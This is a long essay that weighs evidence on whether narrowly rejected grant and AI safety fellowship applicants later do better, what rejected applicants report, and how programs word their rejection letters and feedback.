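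The near-miss applicants also did not move further from their earlier subjects, judging by the keywords of their papers. They may have chosen more fashionable topics. Under one definition of a fashionable topic, a near-miss raised the share of such papers by 4.2 points, but the result was not quite significant, and there was no sign of an effect under two other definitions. Adjusting for topic did not reduce the advantage in hit papers. When the researchers adjusted for all these possible explanations together, the estimated effect on hit papers was 7.1 points, slightly larger than before.

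The researchers suggest that the remaining explanation may be effort, determination or lessons learned from failure, none of which appears in grant and publication records. This is plausible, especially as NIH applicants receive reviewers' comments that they can use to improve a proposal. But the researchers reached this explanation by ruling out others, and their tests do not rule out an unmeasured difference in who stayed.

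### The same comparison at six other funders

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, by Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), covers 109,624 applications to 14 programmes. Three of the six funders are Canadian, and the others are Austria's and Luxembourg's national research funds and Britain's Wellcome Trust. The researchers used the same data to test both the Matthew effect and the early-career setback effect. The two seem hard to reconcile at first, because if near-misses go on to do better work, one would expect them to win more of the later grants.

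Near the cutoff, 20% of funded applicants and 18% of unfunded ones later won a grant for more experienced researchers. This gap is much smaller than in the Dutch Veni competitions, and Traag and colleagues put the probability that early funding gave no advantage at about 9%. Using a statistical model of all the applications, including those far from the cutoff, they estimate that 36% of funded and 29% of unfunded applicants of average quality had applied again after five years. They found no consistent sign that reviewers gave earlier winners higher scores.

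The study measured the quality of people's later work by comparing each paper's citations with the average for its field and year, so a score of 2 means twice the average. Among people near the cutoff who applied again five years later, papers from the years between the two applications averaged 6.35 for near-misses and 3.90 for narrow winners. This early-career setback effect is larger, in relative terms, than the one at NIH.

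But the near-miss advantage appears only among reapplicants. When the researchers included everyone near the cutoff, whether or not they had applied again, near-misses and narrow winners had almost the same citation scores after the first decision. Even among reapplicants, the two groups hardly differed on papers published after the second application. When the researchers used a ten-year gap between applications instead of five, they found no advantage for near-misses at any of the funders.

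The five-year result may depend on a single country. One reviewer of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* for the journal eLife points out that the effect seems to come only from the Austrian Science Fund. Near-misses were also ahead in Luxembourg and at Canada's health research agency, but those differences could be due to chance. Narrow winners were ahead at the other two Canadian funders, again not significantly, and no one near the Wellcome Trust's cutoff had applied again in the relevant period. The Austrian fund is also unusual in that, across all its applicants, 23% of those who had lost an early grant won a later one, compared with 16% of those who had won one. Another reviewer asked whether the fund has different rules for reapplicants or more competing funders.

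The reviewer who noticed the Austrian result also thought the paper should be more direct about how narrow the replication is. The paper's abstract describes the early-career setback effect as replicating but not robust. The Research on Research Institute, which ran the project, is more direct in its summary, *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, which reports "little robust evidence" for the effect across funders.

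The paper came out in June 2025, with a second version in August. eLife lists it under *Meta research* and rates its findings as important and its evidence as convincing. As of August 2026, the eLife version had not been revised, so the reviewers' questions remained open, including a request for the full ten-year analysis. Wang, Jones and Wang do not appear to have published a reply.

### How selection can create an advantage

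Traag and colleagues attribute the advantage of those who persist after a near-miss to collider bias, which also makes the Vidi success rates hard to interpret. This bias can produce such an advantage even when rejection doesn't change anyone's work.

Suppose there are ten narrow winners and ten near-misses. In each group, the quality of people's work after the decision runs from 1 to 10, with one person at each level, so both groups have a mean of 5.5. Every second winner applies again, largely regardless of how good their work was. The near-misses are warier, and only the best three apply again.

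| Group | Quality of those who apply again | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Near-misses | 8, 9, 10 | 9 |
| Narrow winners | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 |
| Narrow winners, trimmed to the best three | 6, 8, 10 | 8 |

Anyone who studies only reapplicants will conclude that the near-misses do much better work. Trimming the winners to their best three, a step similar to conservative removal, makes the two groups equal in size but still gives the near-misses a false advantage of one point, because the winner with a 9 never applied again and is still missing from the comparison.

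Trimming would have worked if the winners had also decided whether to apply again based on how well their work was going. The best five, with scores from 6 to 10, would then have applied again, and the best three of those would have scored 8, 9 and 10, the same as the near-misses. The test that Wang, Jones and Wang relied on is therefore sound if quality affects both groups' decisions in the same way, but too weak if it affects near-misses' decisions more.

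Their finding that weaker people left both groups suggests that the truth is less extreme than the toy case. But that finding is based on records from before the grant decision, and near-miss applicants may well decide whether to try again based on what happens afterwards. Wang, Jones and Wang's definition of an active researcher doesn't rule this out. To count as active over a given period, someone had to apply for or receive an NIH grant after it ended. By then people knew how their papers had turned out, and those with a recent success had more reason to apply.

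The selection would not need to be very strong. Imagine that 70% of narrow winners and 58% of near-misses stayed. These rates are made up, but the 12-point difference is about right. Assume also that everyone publishes equally often and that the winners who left were as good as those who stayed. For the near-misses as a whole to match the winners' hit rate of 13.3%, those who left would need a rate of about 9.4%, compared with 16.1% for those who stayed:

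$$0.58 \times 16.1 + 0.42 \times 9.4 \approx 13.3$$

A gap that size between people who give up on a funder and those who return to it seems quite possible. If the winners who left were also weaker than those who stayed, the near-misses who left would have to be even weaker.

### Which explanation fits better

The best evidence for selection comes from studies that follow everyone, including people who never applied again. Near-misses at the six funders had no advantage on this measure. Near-misses and narrow winners in the Dutch competitions also had similar citation records after the decision. The British comparison by Stavropoulou and Viney is less rigorous but supports the same conclusion. If rejection usually made people better researchers, at least one of these comparisons should show the rejected applicants doing better.

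In the original study, Wang, Jones and Wang repeated their analysis with everyone who had published at least one paper in the period, whether or not they had reapplied to NIH, and near-misses again did better. Someone with no papers has no hit rate, so this check leaves out almost nobody who could affect the comparison. If this check is right, selection among reapplicants cannot fully explain the result at NIH. Traag and colleagues list three methods that the original study used to deal with people dropping out, but this check isn't among them. The most useful next step would be a new analysis of NIH records that follows every applicant, but NIH restricts access to the data.

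The two studies may also disagree because they covered different kinds of grant and used different measures. An R01 is a large grant that pays for a laboratory, while some of the programmes in the replication support people just after a PhD. The six funders supplied only averages for each person, so the replication could compare mean citations but not the share of papers that became hits.

An eLife reviewer of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* offers a third explanation. Many funders expect early-career award winners to start a new line of research, which takes time to set up and more time to attract citations. Winners would then fall behind for a few years and catch up later, even if rejection did not improve the losers' work. This fits the replication, where the near-misses' advantage after five years had disappeared after ten. It fits the NIH results less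 well, because the near-misses there were still ahead in years six to ten and the narrow winners' papers had not improved significantly.

The replication has weaknesses of its own, most of which Traag and colleagues acknowledge. They followed people only within one funder, so they couldn't distinguish a near-miss who won a grant from a different funder or moved abroad from one who gave up. Most of the programmes had no sharp cutoff because panels discussed the scores before deciding, so the researchers estimated where the cutoff lay and compared the five funded and five unfunded applicants closest to it. The funded and unfunded groups looked alike in age, publications and earlier citations, but something else that swayed the panel could also have affected people's later careers.

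Their model has to estimate each applicant's quality from review scores and citations. In the main version, early funding raises later citations, the reverse of an early-career setback effect. When the researchers assume that citations follow quality more closely, early funding lowers later citations instead. The model is therefore poor evidence about whether funding or rejection improves anyone's work, though it is good evidence that winners apply more often, a result that held under every assumption they tried and at nearly every funder.

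Their direct evidence of selection is also modest. If stronger near-misses were more likely to apply again, one might expect those who reapplied to have had better records even before the rejection. They had more citations than the winners who applied again, 4.79 times the average against 4.24, but chance could explain the difference. As in the NIH case, however, the decision to reapply may have depended more on how people's work went after the rejection, which cannot be seen in earlier records.

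Selection is probably the main reason for the pattern at the six funders. At NIH it may be only part of the reason, and those who persisted may really have improved. Neither set of results supports telling applicants that rejection will make them stronger. Wang, Jones and Wang warn against putting obstacles in the way of young scientists, because people have to survive a setback before they can benefit from it.

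Even if the NIH effect is entirely real, it may only offset the losses from near-misses who leave. At the made-up rates used earlier, 70 of 100 narrow winners remain active researchers, compared with 58 of 100 near-misses. If each of those 58 publishes 19% more hit papers than a narrow winner does, together they produce about as many as 69 narrow winners would. The funder gets roughly the same number of hits, but 12 more researchers have left its system. That would still be impressive for a group that started with less money, but it doesn't justify a funder being less careful about whom it rejects.

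Whichever explanation is right, near-misses who come back do work at least as good as that of people who narrowly won, so people judging applications have no reason to mark someone down for an earlier near-miss. The explanation matters more to a near-miss who is deciding whether to try again. If rejection teaches people something, most of those who persist can hope to gain from it. If the pattern is due to selection, the good results come from people whose work was already going well, and a near-miss whose work has stalled can't expect the same.

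An AI safety fellowship could easily make the same mistake. Suppose fellows admitted on their second attempt get better ratings from their mentors than fellows admitted on their first. The program might conclude that the first rejection pushed them to improve, but it would see the same result if nobody had improved and the weaker near-misses had given up.

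## What rejected AI safety applicants report

No AI safety program, funder or survey appears to have published a study that follows rejected applicants over time. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programs, including MATS, SPAR, Astra and the Anthropic fellowship. None had published a follow-up of the people it rejected, or of any other comparison group. The remaining evidence is one interview study and scattered forum posts and comments. These can show how a rejection leads someone to leave the field, or how someone gets past it, but they provide almost no evidence of how often either happens.

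### What programs and funders have looked at

A follow-up would take fairly little work. Programs hold applicants' names and scores, and LinkedIn and conference proceedings would show who was working in the field 18 months later, without a survey. Thomas-Walters adds that programs would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data this way. Mentors at SPAR and MATS choose from separate lists, so the audit is too optimistic when it describes every program as having a ready-made group of near-misses. But MATS doesn't need a single ranking to find out whether the people on its waiting list still work on AI safety.

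MATS has come closest to surveying rejected applicants. It asked Summer 2026 applicants whether they had applied before, and 567 of about 2,200 said yes. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, one of MATS's unsigned analyses from May 2026, reports that 15.2% of returning applicants were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. MATS didn't ask when returning applicants had previously applied or how far they had got, but the overview of those analyses recommends recording both in future. People who had given up applying didn't see the question.

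Programs and funders mostly study the people who got in. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and got 123 responses, though according to the write-up, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. Christopher Clay has assembled the largest set of alumni profiles, covering about 650 people from nine fellowships, and roughly estimates that 4.5% of them work at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Some people in the field worry that rejected applicants end up in such jobs too, but nobody has estimated how many do. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, has a similar gap in its evidence. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of its staff, relies on surveys and conversations about how past programs affected people who work on AI safety now.

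This may change, as ML4Good said in the comments on the audit that it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort. A leader of MATS objected to a more ambitious proposal to allocate one round's places by lottery among the best applicants, arguing that AI will match human abilities across the board within a few years, that volunteer mentors won't take fellows they didn't choose, and that the results would arrive too late. Thomas-Walters pointed out in reply that none of these objections is a reason not to look up past applicants.

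### Experienced professionals trying to get in

The interview study appeared in 2026 on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that many AI safety organisations grew out of. The researchers interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field or had recently entered it, and 7 people involved in hiring. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in areas such as law, government, technology and health care. Most of the 18 came to the study through an earlier article by the same team about the field's hiring problems, so people with a grievance were probably more likely to take part. The researchers didn't separate those who had found a job from those still looking, so the study gives no success rate.

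Thirteen people called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made. One applied for a post managing a small team and went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial. Another finished weeks of applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who didn't know about the earlier submissions.

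On the hiring side, one organisation had received 670 applications for a single special projects post, and one hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to go further. These are mostly jobs rather than fellowships, but such numbers produce near-misses in the same way. The same happened at the Lateral Workshop, a three-day program for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, which drew over 700 applications for its first cohort. Jacob writes in *Lateral Workshop applications* that the organisers had no room for some people they wanted and must have misjudged a handful of others.

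Seven interviewees said the lack of feedback was one of the main things the field could fix. People often couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill, had applied at the wrong time or had described their experience in terms the reader didn't recognise. Nine candidates didn't know what organisations were looking for, and three organisations said they had trouble reading credentials from outside the field. One interviewee spoke of "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". The reason for a rejection matters because someone who lacks a skill should train, while someone whose CV confused the reader should rewrite it and apply elsewhere. Applicants who don't know the reason may well give up or spend a year fixing the wrong thing.

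Seven of the professionals had come to feel that carrying on was unsustainable, though the study doesn't give the number who stopped. Five professionals had turned to projects of their own, such as a consultancy or a new organisation, and three more were considering it. A follow-up that counted only jobs at established organisations would record these people as having left the field, even if they were working on AI safety every day.

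Three interviewees said they could afford the change but knew others who could not. Three had won a career-transition grant or a paid fellowship.

### Accounts of people leaving

Almost all recorded accounts of people who left come from others who stayed. An organiser of the AI safety club at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) describes a friend who spent more than two hours applying for the club's introductory fellowship. The club turned him down, and he lost interest completely and took up ordinary machine-learning work. A second friend got in, did not get into any outside fellowship, and is now doing a software internship. The organiser's sister, a medical student, applied for a call with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. The charity declined, and she had nothing more to do with effective altruism.

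The first friend left after a very small setback: he didn't get into a student club's beginners' course, which he could presumably have tried again within a year. If many people leave this early, they won't appear in MATS's or Astra's figures. But someone who loses interest after one two-hour application may not have been very attached to the subject, and nobody knows what he would have done with a place. The organiser told these stories in answer to an application question about how to make AI go well, and argued that the field needs more personal support and community, so friends who left for lack of either were the natural ones to mention.

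The same essay describes an online panel that BlueDot held on 22 May 2026, called "AI Safety Needs Generalists — Here's How to Get In". Some of the audience had just missed out on the first round of the Generator Residency, a program for generalists, and many were in mid-career. In the chat, attendees expressed frustration and asked how a field so short of people could be so selective. The panellists advised them to produce work that others could easily judge and to show that they took the risk of extinction seriously. The organiser thought this was useful advice on beating other applicants but didn't answer the question. The shortage of people who can supervise newcomers probably explains much of the selectivity. Despite their frustration, these attendees were still interested enough in joining the field to come to an event about how to get in.

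In the interview study, alumni of programs for career changers also said that a meaningful number of people in their cohorts had decided they couldn't get into the field and gone elsewhere, including some with long experience in technology and finance. In a few cases, leaders of the organisations that run such programs had advised interviewees to consider another direction.

An exchange on the EA Forum is the closest thing to an overall picture. Someone asked whether anyone had studied what happens to people just below the funding bar, such as whether they take jobs making AI more capable, earn money to give away, or drop out of effective altruism. Nobody could point to a study. One person replied that many of those they knew were software engineers or were living on short grants while they learned new skills, and that a couple had started master's degrees or PhDs after rejections. The reply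 excluded anyone who had stopped engaging with AI safety altogether, because the writer no longer knew them, so it doesn't cover the people the question was mostly about.

The person who asked the question compared people below the bar to a military reserve. If new money let the field take on 300 people a year instead of 100, it would want many of the people it had ranked 101st to 200th in earlier years. By then they would have other careers and might have to take a large pay cut to return. Their decision would depend partly on whether they still felt welcome.

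### Accounts of people staying

Most people who describe getting past rejection had a job or a good alternative the whole time. The applicant who tried every open fellowship and gave a spotlight talk at MATS was living in South Africa, and planned to get a fellowship, then quit work, then sell everything in the flat. The applicant applied to seven programs from about July. Several rejected the applicant, and MATS accepted in mid-November. The applicant gave notice the following Monday, having earned a salary throughout the roughly four months in which the rejections came.

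A fellow in the Autumn 2026 round of MATS applied to nine streams and got an offer from one. Astra and OpenAI's safety fellowship had already turned this person down. The fellow also had a place on a master's course at Carnegie Mellon University and an internship at a large technology company. The eight unsuccessful stream applications are better evidence of how much mentors disagree about the same person than of persistence, because they belonged to the same round as the offer and the fellow never had to decide whether to try again after them.

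The UCLA organiser went from having no experience of training AI models to taking part in SPAR six months later, after possibly more rejections than the friends had faced. The organiser mostly credits senior members of the club, who offered advice, introductions and frequent reminders to keep rejection in perspective. But the friend who left also knew someone in the club, the organiser, so knowing someone in the field is evidently not always enough.

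Another person had applied for every advertised AI safety fellowship and scholarship for at least five years and won none, but works in the field anyway, advising decision-makers at major technology organisations. Politicians cited this applicant's work in parliament twice in one year. The applicant recommends that others keep applying, look beyond effective altruism, and accept that they may never get a place. A study that measured success by later fellowships would have counted this person as unsuccessful.

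The adviser was answering an undergraduate who had been rejected from every fellowship and summer position and couldn't tell whether the cause was inexperience or a poor approach. Unlike most rejected applicants who write about it, the undergraduate wrote before knowing how things would turn out. The replies suggested hackathons, career coaching and building skills elsewhere for a while, but the thread has no follow-up.

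Clay, who assembled the alumni profiles, also struggled at first. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* (2025) describes Clay's six months of unsuccessful applications after Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people not yet at university. Clay had expected the next stage to be fairly easy. An early success may make later rejections harder to take if it leads people to think they have already passed the main test.

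A longer thread on the EA Forum collects rejection stories, most of them about jobs and universities outside AI safety. It opens with the story of a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, which had turned the host down for another role in 2018. After a few days at a friend's home, the host reread the rejection email and noticed specific advice to gain experience in a particular kind of research. The host then got a research job, and a year and a half later 80,000 Hours invited the host to apply again. Another contributor was rejected for most of about 100 jobs after college and got through it with a friend's help on CVs and interview practice. A third went back to clean technology after some rejections, because employers there wanted people with that experience and the work restored some confidence.

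### Who writes and who doesn't

Written accounts by rejected applicants almost certainly overrepresent people who later got into a program and underrepresent those who left the field. As an invented example, suppose a program rejects 100 people, of whom 60 leave the field, 30 stay without ever getting into a program, and 10 get into one later. If five of those 10 write about it, along with two of the 30 and one of the 60, then five of the eight accounts are by people who got in and only one is by someone who left.

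People who have left the field have little reason to post on a forum for those who stayed. Those still applying have a reason to keep quiet, because they may need the same organisations later. One interviewee held back criticism of an organisation because it also gave references. Successful applicants don't have this worry, and people ask them for advice. yeedrag, who kept a diary of an unsuccessful MATS application, hopes readers won't take it for "a brag", which suggests that yeedrag had more than rejections to report.

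In 2019 an anonymous post on the EA Forum described a year of unsuccessful applications to effective altruist organisations. Most of today's fellowships didn't exist then, so the post is weak evidence about current applicants, but it does suggest that people find it easier to write about failure anonymously.

The advice has the same bias. The Autumn 2026 fellow recommends writing about unusual research ideas in great detail, which may be right, but applicants who did that and were rejected have not written guides, so nobody can compare the two groups. The interview study is less affected because the researchers sought out people who were still trying. Even so, seven of 18 volunteers is not an estimate of how many applicants run out of patience.

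### How these applicants differ from grant applicants

Without a follow-up of rejected AI safety applicants, data on research grant applicants remain the best guide to how many near-misses leave their field. The Dutch figures suggested that most applicants who skipped the next competition were still in academia. There are good reasons to doubt that AI safety applicants would be as likely to stay in their field.

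Someone who narrowly misses a Veni usually remains a researcher. Many AI safety applicants are students or career changers who aren't in the field yet, so a software engineer who does nothing after a rejection stays outside it. In the round before Summer 2026, 28% of MATS applicants had a doctoral-level education and 71% a bachelor's or master's, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. Attrition should therefore be higher among rejected AI safety applicants, probably by a lot.

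Rejection probably affects some people more than others. Students can often wait for another round and choose a thesis or degree that brings them closer to the field. Career changers who keep their old job can apply for years, though a comfortable job also makes it easy to stop. Those who resign before finding a new position have the least time. They may be the most committed applicants, but they still have to give up if their savings run out. At least three of the interviewed professionals had left stable, well-paid positions while supporting a family.

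AI safety applicants also apply to many programs at once, which should lower attrition, because one offer is enough. It makes a single rejection less informative as well. Imagine two equally large groups of applicants. The stronger ones have a 9% chance at any one program, the weaker ones 1%, and everyone applies to seven programs that decide independently. The chance of getting nothing is then:

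$$\text{stronger: } 0.91^7 \approx 0.52 \qquad \text{weaker: } 0.99^7 \approx 0.93$$

About half of the stronger group gets no offer. Among everyone with seven rejections, 36% belong to the stronger group (0.52 out of 1.45), down from 50% before anyone applied. The drop is fairly small for such a discouraging result. If the programs share biases, such as a distrust of unfamiliar credentials, seven rejections are even less evidence that an applicant belongs to the weaker group.

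An applicant who gets seven rejections within a few weeks could easily take them as the opinion of the whole field. Applying widely probably keeps more people in the field overall, but makes those who get no offers more likely to leave. It also means that a follow-up would have to look beyond one program's records, since someone who narrowly misses a place at MATS may join Astra the same summer.

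The last difference is that many people in AI safety expect powerful AI within a few years, so near-misses may feel they have less time to prepare than those in ordinary science. Someone who expects it in three years will be reluctant to spend two of them on a master's degree. An applicant who needs years of training might reasonably conclude that they would finish too late, and leave the field.

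Urgency can also make people more persistent. A person who thinks the stakes are extreme may put up with more rejection than an academic who wants a grant. Thomas-Walters notes that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests strong motivation, though only among people who got in. Some rejected applicants may stop applying and start their own projects, as five of the interviewed professionals had done. Programs would lose track of these people even though they were still in the field. Short timelines probably lower attrition among near-misses, who can try again within months, and raise it among applicants who would need years of training first.

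## What programs write to the people they reject

Applicants often have only the rejection email to go on when they decide whether to try again. In late August 2026 CalEA, an EA Forum user who was preparing a fellowship at the Lisbon AI Safety Hub, published *How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants*, which compares programs' rejection letters. CalEA and colleagues pooled the letters they had received and asked organisations for more. They started with letters from 20 organisations and had letters from 26 by September. CalEA then used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find what the letters had in common.

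Almost every organisation told applicants to apply again. Nearly half of the letters recommended BlueDot, and many mentioned 80,000 Hours. Organisations also often suggested publishing something, such as a research project or a forum post, so that the next reviewer has work to judge. A few organisations sent only a few sentences, with no guidance.

CalEA doubts that all of this helps. Most people who apply to a competitive fellowship have already heard of BlueDot, and someone who has finished its courses and is still told to take them may feel stuck at the start. Applying again is also not good advice for someone who wants to study the inner workings of AI models and was just rejected from a communications program.

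The letters came from one circle of applicants and from organisations willing to share them, which were presumably happier with what they send, so they are not a random sample. CalEA had only one letter from most programs, so some programs may have other versions that nobody in the circle received. CalEA did not publish the letters, out of respect for the organisations' work, so outsiders can't check the summary or Claude's reading of the letters.

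### Letters for different kinds of applicant

Many of the organisations send everyone the same letter, however close they came. ML4Good has seven versions with a shared structure. It puts near-misses on a waiting list, invites overqualified applicants to teach at its camps, and points people who chose the wrong stream towards a better one. Long-shots and people at the wrong career stage get separate versions. Writing seven letters takes a while, but then a reviewer only has to record the reason for each rejection. People who won a place at an earlier camp but couldn't attend can fill in a short form, ML4Good's *Autumn '26 Re-application*, which is mainly about what they have done since.

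MATS sends different letters at different stages. One of CalEA's colleagues reached the third stage and received long comments on a work test, with reading chosen for that project. A language model had written much of this feedback. Applicants may find that a little unfair, because MATS's *Frequently asked questions* forbids them to use language models for any part of an application unless a test or form allows it. Still, using a model probably makes it practical to give detailed comments. More worryingly, a model can find faults in almost any work test, whether or not those faults were why the mentor preferred someone else. MATS also says on its application page that an earlier application doesn't count against people, and it lets those who applied in earlier 2026 rounds reuse their answers.

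Constellation's letter explains what its staff look for and what successful applicants had done to stand out, with separate advice for different subjects and levels of experience. In the comments on CalEA's post, its lead author asked how to improve the letter. Applicants can find out some of what Constellation looks for before they apply. The *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, for example, asks for people who know the catastrophic risks from AI well and are "highly agentic", which roughly means that they start things without waiting for instructions. A rejected applicant could learn more about the risks, but would struggle to know how to become more agentic.

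MARS, a mostly online research program that starts with two weeks in Cambridge, writes to rejected applicants again about a month later with more information and encouragement. The Lateral Workshop sends its top applicants a separate email saying they came close, and SPAR does the same for people in its top 10%.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which helps people into AI policy jobs in the United States, is the most generous to near-misses. Its call for applications, *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026), offers participants mentoring, introductions to hiring managers and up to $100,000 each in career funding. Top applicants who don't get in receive an invitation to an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington, $400 of credit towards having their applications reviewed, and a place on Horizon's talent lists. The workshop may be the three-day event in *Apply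 by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026), although anyone exploring a career in AI policy could apply for that one. Most programs could not afford all this, but sending top applicants a separate email costs very little.

### Two templates

CalEA later wrote two template rejection letters with Claude's help, one for long shots and one for near-misses. They are for the Lisbon fellowship and any other program that wants to copy them. CalEA considers two letters the bare minimum and thinks individual feedback is better wherever a program has the staff for it.

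The long-shot letter explains that the hub had more strong applicants than places. It lists ways to start learning alone, invites the reader to the hub's online chat, monthly meetups and guest lectures, and encourages them to apply again. The near-miss letter tells the reader they were among the strongest applicants and explains what the hub values most. It recommends work beyond the introductory courses and suggests a weekend hackathon, where the reader could meet collaborators and finish a project to show the next reviewer.

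The long-shot letter is more encouraging than its readers' chances justify. CalEA means it for people who need a lot more training, but it says that the hub turned away people "we'd have been glad to work with" and that the decision is no judgement on their potential. A long-shot applicant could easily conclude that they nearly got in. The near-miss letter is more honest, though it says applicants stood out on some of the hub's criteria without naming which. Reviewers who read closely enough to identify the near-misses could probably add a sentence to each letter naming those criteria.

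### Letters that went wrong

The applicant who spent 22 hours on MATS also kept notes on other programs. The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley mistakenly invited everyone to the second stage of its 2026 summer internship. An hour later it rejected those who had not got through, and a week after that it sent them a second rejection. Some people were quite upset. MARS, whose follow-up letter CalEA praises, sent a second-round rejection that showed each recipient the names of everyone else rejected in that round.

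The same applicant nearly lost a place in SPAR because of a mistake by the program. The applicant received an email saying they had been rejected from every project, but two mentors who had interviewed them then got in touch, surprised that they weren't in the program. The mistake came from a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and Kairos corrected it. If the mentors hadn't written, the applicant would have had no reason to question the email.

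ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge whose name then stood for Existential Risk Alliance, included many links to other opportunities in its 2023 rejection email. Spam filters caught some of these emails, and those applicants thought ERA had never replied. Programs that copy a template with a long list of resources could have the same problem, and might do better to put the list on a web page and link to that.

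### Praise that everyone receives

The applicant who tried every open fellowship before getting into MATS describes a typical rejection in which the program wrote that it was "impressed by your profile", which was nice to hear but rang hollow. Employers send similar rejections. In a World Economic Forum article (2020), a job-seeker who had applied for 100 jobs counted 36 rejections, most with the same sentence about "highly qualified candidates".

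How much a rejected applicant can learn from praise depends on who else receives it. Suppose 3 of every 100 rejected applicants are near-misses, roughly the share of rejected MATS applicants who were on the waiting list.

| Who receives the praise | Chance that a reader who receives it is a near-miss |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 3% |
| The 3 near-misses and half of the others | 6% |
| The 3 near-misses and 5 others | 38% |
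| Only the 3 near-misses | 100% |

In the first two cases the praise is almost useless as evidence, but a newcomer may not know that and may spend months on an application with little chance of success. Applicants who have had several such letters learn to ignore compliments and will probably ignore a sincere one too. Programs that praise everyone therefore make it harder for other programs to encourage their near-misses. "You were in the top 10%" works better because it can't be true of everybody, although it isn't clear how SPAR determines this when its mentors choose from separate lists.

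Telling people how many others applied can also backfire. When Coefficient Giving rejected applicants for its grantmaking jobs, it told them by email that it had received more than 1,500 applications, presumably to soften the rejection. An EA Forum user called schizoid rentoid quoted the email as proof that the field's claims of a shortage were false. The email also described what the strongest candidates had done well, but the user was too angry about the number to care about that.

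### Arguments for individual feedback

Feedback would spare rejected applicants from guessing what to fix, and programs often already have the information because they score and rank people. One EA Forum user suggested that any organisation with more than about 100 applicants should send each person their scores, their rank and the cutoff. Someone who came 156th out of 900, when 100 went through, would learn more from those numbers than from encouragement.

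Another forum user had received scores like these, along with anonymised scores for everyone else. The user's own scores were much lower than expected, and the user felt bad for a day or two. They still considered the scores the best feedback they had ever received on an application, though they wished the organisation had explained its scoring.

Another commenter criticized a funder that considered it impossible to give constructive feedback on thousands of applications, but believed it could judge them within two weeks, well enough to give away at least $100 million a year. The commenter thought that these could not both be true for long, and that applicants would benefit even from knowing whether anyone had spent more than a minute on their proposal. The first point is weaker, because quick judgements can be good enough on average to spend money well, even if the reasons behind any one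 of them would be little use to the applicant.

### Arguments against it

The Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers in New York, used to give honest feedback to most rejected applicants who asked. Its *Admissions feedback* explains why it stopped. Staff spent hours working out what to say, and longer feeling guilty about late replies. Applicants then disputed the decisions or complained that the comments weren't specific enough. The comments came from someone who had spent at most 20 or 30 minutes with the applicant, and the center expects that it gets dozens of decisions wrong in each batch. This is good evidence that giving feedback burdens staff, but weaker evidence that feedback doesn't help, since people who quietly took the advice had less reason to write back.

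ERA's experience was happier. In 2023 it accepted 31 of 556 applicants. Of the roughly 525 it rejected, 23 asked for feedback and 19 got it, mostly as short notes, with an occasional call for people who had reached an interview. ERA has since become much more competitive. According to a rejected applicant, ERA's Winter 2026 fellowship drew more than 3,000 applications for 30 places. If 4.4% of those people asked for feedback, as in 2023, and each reply took 20 minutes, the work would come to about 43 hours:

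$$2{,}970 \times \frac{23}{525} \approx 130 \text{ requests} \qquad 130 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \text{ hour} \approx 43 \text{ hours}$$

Giving every applicant individual feedback would take nearly 1,000 hours of staff time, which is a strong argument against doing it. Staff time is a fairly weak argument against answering only those who ask, though more people would ask if a program advertised the offer.

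Sending out scores has its own problems. A recruiter who tried it upset at least one person, and the caveats and follow-up questions took extra time, though not a huge amount. The recruiter also worried about saying something legally indefensible. A clumsy comment could suggest unlawful discrimination, and a program with applicants in dozens of countries can't easily know all the rules. Nobody sued, but one case is weak evidence about the risk.

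Feedback can also teach applicants to seem stronger than they are. A staff member at XLab, a summer program at the University of Chicago, listed common reasons for rejecting people before an interview. Some had not shown that they were US citizens or had a student visa, some had not explained how their answer was relevant to preventing global catastrophes, and some had sent answers that seemed to come from ChatGPT. Publicising the visa rule saves everyone time. But people who learn that their answers looked like ChatGPT's may just get better at hiding that they used it. The problem is worse at a program like MATS, where a language model grades applications against fixed criteria that people could learn to write for.

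Many reasons for rejection also have little to do with the applicant's ability. A mentor with one place may have liked two people equally. Or the scoring may have penalised something the applicant wouldn't think of as a weakness. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* describes how the central score for Summer 2026 treated research skills, which made up half of the total for the empirical track. MATS multiplied the research rating by 1 if someone's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and by 0.6 if it was distant. Take two people who both have a research rating of 3:

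$$\text{direct: } 0.5 \times 3 \times 1 = 1.5 \qquad \text{distant: } 0.5 \times 3 \times 0.6 = 0.9$$

The second person loses 0.6 points for working in the wrong area. That is a large deduction, since MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that first-time applicants averaged 1.51 overall and 2.44 among those who reached the mentors on the empirical track. A letter that blamed weak research skills would lead this person to work on those skills, when they need a more relevant project or a different stream.

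A program that wanted to be honest in its rejection letters would also have to admit how little it knows, since applications and coding scores poorly predicted how mentors later rated MATS fellows. An applicant who is told that their coding score counted against them might spend months preparing for a test that is a poor guide to research ability.

### Cheaper kinds of feedback

Programs can give more feedback to people who got further. A commenter on CalEA's post who has worked on large hiring rounds suggests general comments for those who fail the first screening and individual ones for finalists. Finalists are few, have usually done the most unpaid work, and are the least likely to benefit from a link to a beginners' course. One program in the wider effective altruism movement started with the first round, after which it sends everyone an automated report with their score on each trait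 and occasionally some advice. An earlier applicant welcomed this but pointed out that rounds two and three had taken much more time, so feedback on those rounds mattered more.

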